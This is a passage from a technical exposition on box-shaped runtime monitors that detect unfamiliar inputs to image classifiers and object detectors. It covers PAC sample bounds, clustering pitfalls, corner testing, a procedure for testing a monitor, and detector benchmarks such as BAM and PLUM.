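2. If at least one training vector lies in every strip, the box reaches into all of them. Whatever it leaves out then lies in the strips, so the false-alarm rate is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. All $n$ vectors miss a given strip with probability $(1-\varepsilon/2d)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$.
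4. The chance that they miss at least one of the $2d$ strips is at most $2d\,e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

*Understanding Machine Learning Solution Manual* (Gonen, 2014) gives the same formula for boxes in any number of dimensions. For 40 neurons, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 5%, it comes to about 11,800 vectors.

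That is more than necessary, because step 4 adds up the chances of missing each strip as if the misses never coincided. Auer and Ortner, in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, leave out several vectors at once instead of one. If the false-alarm rate were above $\varepsilon$, then $p$ new vectors would all fall outside the box with probability above $\varepsilon^p$, and counting how often that can happen gives a bound of

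$$n\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\varepsilon}\Big(D+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of shapes can separate in every possible way. Gonen shows that it is $2d$ for boxes, which gives about 4,500 vectors for 40 neurons. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), this dependence on $D$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is optimal, so a better proof could only improve the constant.

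The table gives the number of vectors for a false-alarm rate of 5%, first on average and then with 95% confidence.

| Neurons | On average | Auer and Ortner | Strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 1,250 | 2,400 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 4,500 | 11,800 |
| 84 | 3,400 | 9,300 | 27,300 |
| 512 | 20,500 | 55,800 | 203,300 |

MNIST has about 6,000 images per digit, which is enough for one box per digit in a layer of 40 neurons. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, which is enough for 84 neurons on average but not with 95% confidence. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, which is far too few to be useful at 512 neurons.

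Auer and Ortner's result also covers other shapes whose sides have fixed directions, and each direction counts towards $D$. An octagon for 40 neurons has 3,200 directions, so the bound rises to about 174,000 vectors. No such bound exists for convex hulls, whose sides can face in any direction.

### Where the bounds stop applying

All of this assumes one box and a new vector that is interchangeable with the old ones. Actual monitors usually violate both conditions.

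With several boxes per class, the leave-one-out argument would still work if the division into clusters did not depend on these vectors. For $k$ clusters, at most $2dk$ vectors could then set a bound, and the ceiling would be $2dk/(n+1)$. But k-means finds the clusters in the same vectors, so removing one can move the others to different clusters. Suppose a single neuron has the values 0, 4, 7, 12 and 13, and we use two clusters. The best clustering is {0, 4, 7} and {12, 13}, with the intervals $[0,7]$ and $[12,13]$. The value 4 sets none of the four bounds, so leaving it out should not matter. But without it the best clustering is {0} and {7, 12, 13}, and 4 falls into the gap. Each of the other four values also falls outside the intervals when it is left out, so the monitor would reject every one of the five when built from the other four.

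*Learning Weakly Convex Sets in Metric Spaces* (2021) proves that a program can efficiently learn a union of at most $k$ boxes that don't overlap, by finding the fewest boxes consistent with labelled examples. The guarantee doesn't apply to monitors, because they cluster each class by itself instead. If the boxes may overlap, finding the fewest is NP-complete even in two dimensions, so probably no fast method exists.

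One remedy is to split the recorded vectors into two halves, find the cluster centres with one half and draw the boxes from the other, assigning each vector to its nearest centre. The ceiling $2dk/(n+1)$ then holds. But with 40 neurons and five clusters, a 5% ceiling on the average rate requires about 8,000 vectors of the class in the second half alone.

The other condition fails because the network has already fitted its training images, so their feature vectors are not interchangeable with those of new inputs. Boxes drawn around the training vectors may well be too small for new inputs, and more of the same training data won't fix this. Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor doesn't have to be built from the network's training data. Building it from images the network has never seen restores the bound, but those images must be kept out of training.

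For these reasons, the bounds are better for planning than for certifying a finished monitor. Running the monitor on held-out images gives a better estimate of its false-alarm rate, whatever the clustering algorithm did. If it rejects 20 of 1,000 held-out images that the network classified correctly, the false-alarm rate is about 2%, give or take half a percentage point.

### Training on some classes and monitoring all of them

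Familiar data is enough to measure false alarms, but measuring misses requires unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues get these by training a network on only the first $k$ of a dataset's $n$ classes. They build the monitor from the same training images, then run both on the test images of all $n$ classes. They repeat this for every $k$ from 2 to $n-1$ on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for $k$ up to 20 on a traffic sign dataset with 43 classes. Changing the order of the classes made no significant difference.

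The charts show false alarms, misses and correct warnings as shares of all test images, which makes the results for different $k$ hard to compare. About 80% of the MNIST test images are unfamiliar with two known digits, but only about 10% with nine. Each $k$ also has its own network, and some are worse than others. The network for 19 traffic signs made more errors than the one for 18, so its monitor had more errors to detect.

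The softmax threshold did badly when few classes were known, partly because the largest softmax value is always at least 0.5 with two classes, so a fixed threshold is less strict than with ten. Henzinger and colleagues rescaled the threshold to allow for this (0.9 becomes 0.95 for two classes), but it still did badly.

In a second version of the monitor, the boxes were also built from the test images of the known classes. This eliminated the false alarms, but that is not evidence that the monitor works well, because by the first proposition it accepts any correctly classified image used to build it. The more informative result is that the larger boxes often still excluded nearly as many images of unknown classes. Most of the original monitor's false alarms therefore came from regions where unknown classes seldom land, and more training data would probably have removed them with little loss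 of detection.

Henzinger and colleagues describe this as simulating convergence. No familiar image in the test can enlarge the boxes any further. In deployment, the same step would require the correct labels of future inputs before they arrive, but it is still a good diagnostic during development. If adding held-out images to the boxes makes the misses rise sharply, collecting more data won't fix the monitor, and the features, the clusters or the shape must change.

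### Looking for empty corners

Testing with hidden classes shows only how the monitor handles the classes someone thought to hide. Another approach is to search the boxes for regions that the monitor accepts although no training vector lies nearby. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) searches the corners of the boxes for such regions.

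They choose a small width $\delta_j$ for each neuron $j$. A corner is a part of the box in which every neuron is within $\delta_j$ of either its lowest or its highest value. It is unsupported if it contains no training vector. A box for $d$ neurons has $2^d$ corners. For 40 neurons that is about 1.1 trillion, of which the 60,000 training images of MNIST can support at most one in 18 million. Unsupported corners must therefore exist, and the task is to find the emptiest ones.

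The method turns each feature vector into a string of bits, with the same number of bits for every neuron. With three bits, a neuron near its lower bound gets 000 and one near its upper bound gets 111. In the range between, the lower half gets 001 and the upper half gets 011. Each step up the range changes exactly one bit, so the Hamming distance between two strings (the number of bits in which they differ) is the number of steps between the two vectors, added up over all neurons.

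The box around the four example vectors used to compare the shapes, (0, 0), (2, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 2), is $[0,4]\times[0,4]$. With a width of 0.5, the strings are as follows.

| Vector | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 000 | 000 |
| (2, 1) | 011 | 001 |
| (4, 4) | 111 | 111 |
| (1, 2) | 001 | 011 |

The four corners have the strings 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. The first and last belong to training vectors. The corner at (4, 0) has the string 111000, which differs in two bits from the nearest training string, 011001. The corner at (0, 4) is also two bits from its nearest training string. Both corners remain if the search discards only corners within one bit of a training vector, but not if it discards those within two bits.

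A trillion corners are too many to list, so Cheng and colleagues store sets of strings as binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent a huge set compactly and let a program combine or subtract whole sets without listing their members. The program builds one diagram for all training strings and one for all corners, and subtracts the first from the second. It then widens the training set one bit at a time, by adding every string that differs from a member in a single position, and subtracts the widened set too. The remaining corners are those farther than the chosen distance from every training vector. If the monitor has several boxes, the program also drops any corner that lies well inside another box.

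They tested this on the penultimate layers of two networks, with 40 neurons for MNIST and 84 for the traffic signs. For each network, they took 1,000 unsupported corners, sampled ten points from each and ran them through the rest of the network. On MNIST, many points from corners more than three bits away from every training vector got a high softmax value. The monitor would accept such points, and the network would classify them with high confidence in a region that contained no training examples.

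Their repair retrains only the layers after the monitored one, so the feature vectors don't change and the boxes remain valid. The new training set contains the old feature vectors with their correct labels, plus the corner points with a target of 0.1 for every digit. After retraining, all the corner points had a softmax value of about 0.1. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images (about 60 images) and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images (about 4 images). A softmax value close to 0.1 then serves as an extra warning for inputs that land near those corners.

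But the repair can't work for every corner. Only the output layer comes after the penultimate layer, so only its weighted sums can be retrained. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the box's corners, so if the ten outputs were equal at every corner, they would be equal throughout the box, and the network could no longer recognise any digit. With 40 neurons, equal outputs at just 41 corners would have the same effect, unless those corners all lie in one hyperplane. The 1,000 corners in the experiment therefore probably had the same values on most neurons. The paper describes no test on corners left out of the retraining, and it would be surprising if they had all become harmless.

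It is also unclear whether any real image reaches these corners. If two neurons always rise together, no image can put one at its lowest value and the other at its highest. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making images for a given corner. The first was to trace each neuron's value back to parts of the image, then try to assemble a new image from the parts that drive each neuron to its extreme. This failed. On a 20 km/h sign, for instance, the parts behind a neuron's highest value were largely the same as those behind its lowest.

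The second way starts from a training image and changes its pixels step by step to move the feature vector towards the corner and the network's prediction away from the correct class. In one case, the feature vector of an altered 1 landed in the chosen corner, and the network classified the image as a 4. The search often had trouble with narrow corners. Cheng and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, and that proving this would take formal verification.

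Corner testing is best for finding places to look. It measures neither false alarms nor misses. They also define the monitor with all classes pooled. A monitor with separate boxes for each class accepts a corner point only if the network predicts the matching class there, which should make some empty corners less dangerous. Besides retraining, they suggest splitting the boxes further to cut off the unrealistic corners.

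### A procedure for testing a monitor

A reasonable test needs four sets of inputs besides the network's training data, and the separation between them matters more than their size.

1. Known classes for tuning. These images set $\tau$, the margin or the cut-off, and neither the network nor the boxes should have used them.
2. Known classes for the final test. The false-alarm rate comes from these images alone, and only once, after all the choices are final.
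3. Unknown inputs for tuning, if one tunes against misses at all.
4. Unknown inputs for the final test, from classes other than those in the third set. They should include classes that resemble the known ones, because fashion items are a very lenient test for a monitor of digits.

The easiest way to get unknown inputs that resemble the known ones is to hold out some of the dataset's classes, but this requires training a separate network without them. The result then applies to the method, not to the monitor that will be deployed with the network trained on all classes. Testing that monitor requires unfamiliar images from outside the dataset.

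The counts should be separate for each predicted class. Wu and colleagues use six counts per class, because an input either belongs to the predicted class or doesn't, and the monitor can accept it, reject it or return "uncertain". It helps to split the inputs that don't belong into those from known classes, which the network confused, and those from unknown classes, because a monitor may catch one kind well and the other poorly. Small counts can mislead, since a monitor that raises no false alarm on 100 held-out images of a class could still have a true false-alarm rate of 3%.

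Wu and colleagues test with equal numbers of known and unknown inputs and remark that the ratio should depend on the application. The ratio has a large effect on precision, the share of warnings that are justified. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 2% of known inputs and catches 70% of unknown ones. Its precision is 97% with equal numbers of each, but 26% if only one input in a hundred is unknown. The false-alarm rate and the share of unknown inputs caught don't depend on the ratio, so they are safer to report.

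The pattern of errors, and how it changes as $\tau$ falls, points to the cause:

| What the counts show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Many misses and few false alarms. As $\tau$ falls, misses and uncertain verdicts drop while correct acceptances stay the same. | The shapes are too coarse. |
| No rejections on the inputs that built the monitor but many on held-out ones, and clusters of only a few vectors. | The shapes are too tight, or there is too little data. |
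| The uncertain verdicts have gone, and each further cut in $\tau$ gains correct rejections only by losing correct acceptances. | The features don't separate good inputs from bad ones, or boxes are the wrong shape for them. |
| Uncertain verdicts persist until the clusters contain single vectors. | The network confuses the classes at this layer. |

A monitor that is too coarse needs a smaller $\tau$ or a different monitored layer. One that is too tight needs a larger $\tau$, a margin or more data, and adding the tuning images to the boxes shows whether more data would help. In the last two cases, a different layer or a shape that keeps relations between neurons may do better. But Wu and colleagues warn that a monitor can't improve how well the network separates the classes, and if every layer gives the same result, the network needs retraining before any monitor will help much.

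## Extending the monitor to object detectors

A classifier gives one answer for a whole image, while an object detector draws a detection rectangle around each object it finds and attaches a class and a confidence to each rectangle. A street scene may produce 30 detections, 29 of them correct, so a single result for the whole image would be of little use. The monitor has to check each detection separately, which requires one feature vector per object.

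Detectors also have an answer that classifiers lack. Most of any photograph is road, sky or wall, and training teaches the detector to treat regions without a labelled object as background. Some detectors have an explicit background class beside "car" and "person". Others compute an objectness score, which estimates whether a region contains any object at all, and drop the regions where it is low. Either mechanism could in principle deal with unknown objects, but detectors still often draw a confident rectangle around one and give it the name of a known class. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a giraffe that a detector labels as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. (The "box" in their title is a detection rectangle.)

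### Where each object gets its feature vector

Faster R-CNN is the standard example of a two-stage detector. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network, the backbone, turns the whole image into a grid of features.
2. A small network scans the grid and proposes rectangles that probably contain an object of some kind.
3. For each proposal, the detector cuts the matching part out of the grid and resamples it to a fixed size, usually 7 by 7 cells.
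4. Two fully connected layers, typically of 1,024 neurons each, process the cut-out. The output layers then compute the class scores, including one for background, and small corrections to the rectangle.

Each proposal goes through the fully connected layers separately, so each has its own vector of 1,024 values. These layers correspond to the last hidden layers of a classifier, and methods for detecting unknown objects usually use their outputs. For example, *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) takes each object's features from the layer just before the class scores.

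Single-stage detectors such as YOLO ("you only look once") skip the proposals and predict rectangles and classes directly from every position in feature grids at a few scales. No layer processes one object alone, but each rectangle comes from a particular grid position, and the values of all channels at that position can serve as its feature vector. This vector describes a patch of the image around that position. The patch's size doesn't adapt to the rectangle, so the vector may include more of the surroundings than a cut-out would.

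Building the monitor takes one more step than for a classifier, because one has to match detections to the labelled objects to keep only the correct ones. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the same class as a labelled object and the area their rectangles share is at least half the area they cover together. At runtime, the detector often draws several rectangles around one object and keeps the most confident, so the monitor needs to check only the ones that remain.

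With detectors, unlike classifiers, the monitor can also raise a false alarm when a rectangle is slightly too large or off-centre, because the feature vector then mixes the car with the road behind it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that fully connected layers are especially sensitive to where the object sits inside the rectangle.

### Boxes for Faster R-CNN

*BAM* (2024) extends the box monitor to Faster R-CNN. The team included Wu and Bensalem, who had worked on the 2021 monitor with a second set of boxes for mistakes, and Cheng, who had worked on the on/off monitor.

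The leading alternative at the time was virtual outlier synthesis (VOS). VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, samples outliers from its low-density regions, and retrains the detector to distinguish them from real objects. This changes both the network and its training, whereas *BAM* leaves the detector unchanged and adds a check on the finished detections.

The monitor reads the fully connected layers with 1,024 neurons. Like the classifier monitors, it clusters each class's features with k-means, but a density setting determines how finely it splits them. A class can have about 8,000 boxes, compared with 70 for a CIFAR-10 class under the square-root rule of Yahiaoui and colleagues. The monitor then enlarges the boxes until they accept 95% of the known objects. The runtime check is the same as for a classifier, and a detection that fails it gets the label "out-of-distribution"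 instead of its class.

This many boxes would be useless without the enlargement, as would small clusters in a wide classifier layer. With 100 vectors in a cluster, a known object can fall outside the box's range on about 20 of the 1,024 neurons, so nearly every known object would fail the check if the boxes were not enlarged.

If the monitor accepts 95% of known objects, one in 20 causes a false alarm. This is a bigger problem for a detector than for a classifier because one image can contain many objects. With 30 known objects in an image, the monitor raises 1.5 false alarms on average, and if the alarms were independent, 79% of such images would have at least one. A monitor in a car would probably need a much lower false-alarm rate per object, or a rule that reacts only to alarms that persist over several video frames.

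*BAM* evaluates the monitor by FPR95, the share of unknown objects it accepts when it is set to accept 95% of known objects, and reports a clear improvement over VOS. It gives no AUROC and compares the monitor only with VOS. The result is therefore encouraging but doesn't show whether boxes do better than simpler checks on the same feature vectors.

### Why many boxes can follow a region with a bend

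*BAM* argues for boxes on the grounds that a union of them need not be convex. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Balls, octagons, zonotopes and convex hulls are all convex, and so is the region where a Gaussian density exceeds a given level, which is an ellipse or, in higher dimensions, an ellipsoid.

Take a layer of two neurons and a class with the vectors (0.1, 4), (0.2, 3), (0.3, 2), (2, 0.3), (3, 0.2) and (4, 0.1). They form two arms along the axes, as might happen if one neuron responds to cars seen from the side and the other to cars seen from the front. The point halfway between (0.3, 2) and (2, 0.3) is (1.15, 1.15). Every convex shape that contains the six vectors contains this point too, however tight the shape is. With one box for each arm,

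$$[0.1,0.3]\times[2,4]\qquad\text{and}\qquad[2,4]\times[0.1,0.3],$$

the monitor rejects it. A region with a bend or a hole works the same way: many small boxes can trace it, much as small tiles can trace a curve.

The monitor rejects (1.15, 1.15) because of the clustering, not because it uses boxes. Two balls or two hulls would also reject it, while one box for the whole class would accept it. Boxes take the least computation when a monitor needs thousands of shapes, but the number of boxes needed to trace a region can grow very quickly with the number of directions in which the region bends.

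### The work per image

With 30 detections, 10 boxes for each class and 1,024 neurons, a full check needs at most

$$30\times10\times1{,}024\times2=614{,}400$$

comparisons per image, since each neuron has a lower and an upper bound. This is negligible next to the detector, which performs many billions of operations on an image.

With 8,000 boxes for every class, the maximum rises to about 490 million comparisons. Stopping at the first exceedance avoids most of them. If checking about 10 neurons rules out a typical wrong box, 30 detections take about 5 million comparisons. Enlarged boxes have fewer exceedances, so the true number probably lies between these two figures.

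The monitor's storage needs are more noticeable. A class with 8,000 boxes takes about 66 MB at four bytes per number. If all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a common collection of labelled photographs, had that many boxes, the monitor would need 1.3 GB, more than most detectors take up.

### Known objects among the unknown ones

Most tests of unknown-object detection follow the benchmark that came with VOS. The detector learns the classes of either PASCAL VOC or BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. The unknown objects come from the general photo collections MS-COCO and OpenImages, restricted to images that supposedly contain no object of a known class. The benchmark labels whole images as unknown, not individual objects, so every detection on these images counts as an unknown object.

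Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, checked the OpenImages part with another detector for more than 500 categories. Of the 1,852 images, 104 contained at least one known object. These were only 5.6% of the images, but their 220 known objects made up 12.8% of all detections by the PASCAL VOC detector and 13.8% by the BDD100K detector. When the detector correctly finds a car in such an image and the monitor correctly accepts it, the benchmark counts this as a miss. The study extends a conference paper about YOLO detectors, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, and shares several authors with *BAM*.

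The errors raised FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points on PASCAL VOC and 5.6 on BDD100K. A rough model shows how this works. Let $p$ be the share of supposedly unknown detections that are really known objects, and suppose the monitor accepts 95% of these, as it does other known objects. If $F$ is the true share of unknown objects that it accepts, then the benchmark reports

$$F_{\text{reported}}=(1-p)\,F+0.95\,p .$$

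With $p=0.1275$, a true FPR95 of 40% appears as 47%, and one of 30% appears as 38.3%. The increase is larger for better monitors, so a gap of 10 points between two monitors shrinks to 8.7, but their order stays the same.

*BAM* used the same test sets, so its published FPR95 figures are probably several points too high. Its advantage over VOS probably still holds, since both methods were tested on the same mislabelled images. The model is less exact for that comparison because VOS retrains the detector, so the two methods monitor somewhat different detections.

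### Unknown objects among the known ones

The reverse mistake affects box monitors more directly because it changes the size of the boxes. The images used to set the 95% level also contain unlabelled objects, such as a camel in a street photograph. Wu, He and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images and 8.7% of those in PASCAL VOC contain at least one object of an unknown class. If the detector mistakes the camel for a horse and the monitor correctly rejects it, the procedure still counts a false alarm and therefore allows fewer real false alarms.

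For example, suppose the images yield 1,000 detections, of which 20 are unknown objects that the monitor would reject. The 95% rule permits 50 rejections, which leaves 30 for the 980 known objects. The boxes therefore have to grow until they accept 96.9% of the known objects instead of 95%, and the larger boxes also accept more unknown ones. This can be avoided by labeling the unknown objects in these images, or by leaving every detection that matches no label out of the calibration.

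Unusual members of the known classes also force a looser cut-off. Wu, He and colleagues found that birds of rare shape or colour got higher anomaly scores than most of the truly unknown objects. They measured the effect on YOLOv10, a single-stage detector trained on PASCAL VOC, with OpenImages as the source of unknown objects. *BAM* had left YOLO to future work, so their experiment also tests its monitor on a new kind of detector. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

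| Method | All known objects | Without the unusual ones |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes (*BAM*) | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 53.8 | 44.7 |
| SCALE | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Largest softmax value | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Largest raw class score | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| Energy score | 93.1 | 93.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from a class mean, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The energy score combines all of the network's class scores into one number.

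Boxes and nearest neighbours perform equally well here, and clearly better than the other methods. Both follow the training vectors locally, while the Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean and a measure of spread. Even these two methods accept more than half of the unknown objects.

The right-hand column may be misleading because its test leaves out unusual birds, which are the hardest cases and will appear when the monitor is in use. Wu, He and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, but the left-hand one is closer to what a user would get.

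### How newer detectors of unknown objects compare

Lee and colleagues provide the most recent broad comparison on the VOS benchmark. It uses Faster R-CNN and covers 14 methods, none of which uses boxes. The table shows a selection, with AUROC first and FPR95 second, both in percent. SAFE trains a small extra network on the detector's features, and PLUM is Lee and colleagues' own method.

| Method | VOC, MS-COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
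|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 83.2 / 72.0 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 75.9 / 80.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.0 / 96.9 | 55.4 / 97.6 | 88.1 / 57.0 | 87.1 / 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 / 60.3 | 82.0 / 60.8 | 90.1 / 42.5 | 90.8 / 39.4 |
| VOS | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| SAFE | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

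Isaac-Medina and Breckon likewise compare ten methods, none of them a box monitor. The only comparison of box monitors with several other methods therefore comes from the group that developed them for detectors. Part of the field has moved to large models that learn from images and text together. The 2026 method *UNI-OOD* uses such a model to judge each object in its context, and its paper lists RUNA as the previous best method. These methods need a second large network, whereas a box monitor adds almost no computation to the detector.

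PLUM reports two findings about what to measure that matter for box monitors. It uses the Mahalanobis distance on the unchanged detector, so anyone could try the same two changes with boxes.

Lee and colleagues measured the distance at different layers of the network. The next table gives the AUROC averaged over the two sources of unknown objects. In the "plain" columns, the method ranks all detections together. In the "grouped" columns, it ranks each detection only against known objects of similar size, and ranks rectangles that touch the edge of the image separately.

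| Layer | VOC, plain | VOC, grouped | BDD100K, plain | BDD100K, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage of the backbone | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| First fully connected layer | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Second fully connected layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Class scores | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

On PASCAL VOC, using the fully connected layers that *BAM* monitors is barely better than guessing at detecting unknown objects. Lee and colleagues explain that these layers serve only to tell the known classes apart, so training doesn't require them to keep the information that distinguishes unknown objects. They instead use the backbone, which comes before these layers, cropping each object's rectangle from the last backbone grid and averaging over its cells to get 2,048 values per object.

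This doesn't prove that boxes fail at the fully connected layers. The Mahalanobis distance did badly on PASCAL VOC in both comparisons, while methods that follow the data more closely did much better. Isaac-Medina and Breckon also take the success of VOS, which learns from the features of the classification head, as a sign that these features carry information about unknown objects. But the 28-point gap between the backbone and the second fully connected layer is large enough to justify testing a box monitor on the pooled backbone features, an experiment nobody seems to have published.

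The other finding is that feature vectors of small objects differ systematically from those of large ones, so a single cut-off treats the two groups unequally. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example. Known objects have a mean distance of 10 when they are small and 0 when they are large, with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean for unknown objects is 2 higher in both groups. Within either group, an unknown object has a larger distance than a known one 92% of the time. But half of all pairs of a known and an unknown object mix the two sizes. In these pairs the small object almost always has the larger distance, whichever one is unknown, so the ranking is right only half the time. The overall AUROC is therefore $0.5\times92+0.5\times50=71$.

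On real detections, a single cut-off on the backbone distance, meant to reject 5% of known objects, rejected between 0.05% and 20% of them on PASCAL VOC, depending on the group, and 37% in the worst group on BDD100K. Ranking each group separately and correcting for the remaining effect of size within each group kept the rates between 0.8% and 7.5% on PASCAL VOC and between 2.6% and 5.8% on BDD100K.

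A box monitor could use the same idea by choosing a separate enlargement for each size group. Like a separate cut-off for each class, this needs enough held-out objects in every group. Detections from the same image aren't independent because they share lighting, camera and scene, so the number of images matters as well as the number of objects.

Even the good scores on this benchmark may partly come from the photographs rather than the objects, because the known and unknown objects come from different collections that can differ in style or scenery. Lee and colleagues tested this by placing rectangles on empty background, where an ideal score would not separate the two collections and would have an AUROC of 50%. PLUM reached 73.5% for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages and stayed within 6 points of 50% in the other three pairings. Lee and colleagues also cite work in which the advantage of VOS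 largely disappeared once the known and unknown objects came from the same collection. The published results for *BAM* come from the same kind of benchmark, and nobody has run the empty-background check on them.

### Objects that the detector never reports

A box monitor for a detector can check only the objects that the detector reports. If the first stage proposes no rectangle around an object, the object has no feature vector. If the detector proposes a rectangle but classifies it as background, or gives it a confidence below the reporting threshold, the monitor normally never receives the vector. The monitor therefore gives no warning about a sofa on the road that the detector misses, and monitoring a better layer or tightening the monitor's boxes would not help.

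Detectors probably often fail to draw a rectangle around an unknown object. In the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, the PASCAL VOC detector produced 1,216 detections above its threshold on the MS-COCO images. Isaac-Medina and Breckon count 930 images in their version of that set, which gives about 1.3 detections per image. MS-COCO images have about seven labelled objects on average. These images probably have fewer, but many of their objects evidently got no rectangle. FPR95 and AUROC leave such objects out, so a detector that misses most unknown objects can still score very well on both.

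Detectors localise unknown objects less often when the objects look nothing like the known classes. They are therefore most likely to miss the objects whose feature vectors would probably lie farthest from every box in the monitor.

Reducing the number of wrong detections can widen the gap further. Wu, He and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on about 2,000 images of things that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, training the detectors to treat these things as background. For a YOLO detector on BDD100K, this removed 91% of the false detections on unknown objects. They consider zero detections on such images ideal. That suits a system that counts cars, but a self-driving car must detect any object lying in its lane. There, a monitor that keeps the rectangle and changes the label from "car" to "unknown" is safer than a detector that reports nothing.

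*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different kind of monitor, which ignores neuron values and checks whether the size and position of each detection rectangle are plausible. The monitor also raises an alarm when an object vanishes between video frames in a part of the image where no object of its class vanished in the training data. This catches some objects that the detector loses, but not those it never found.
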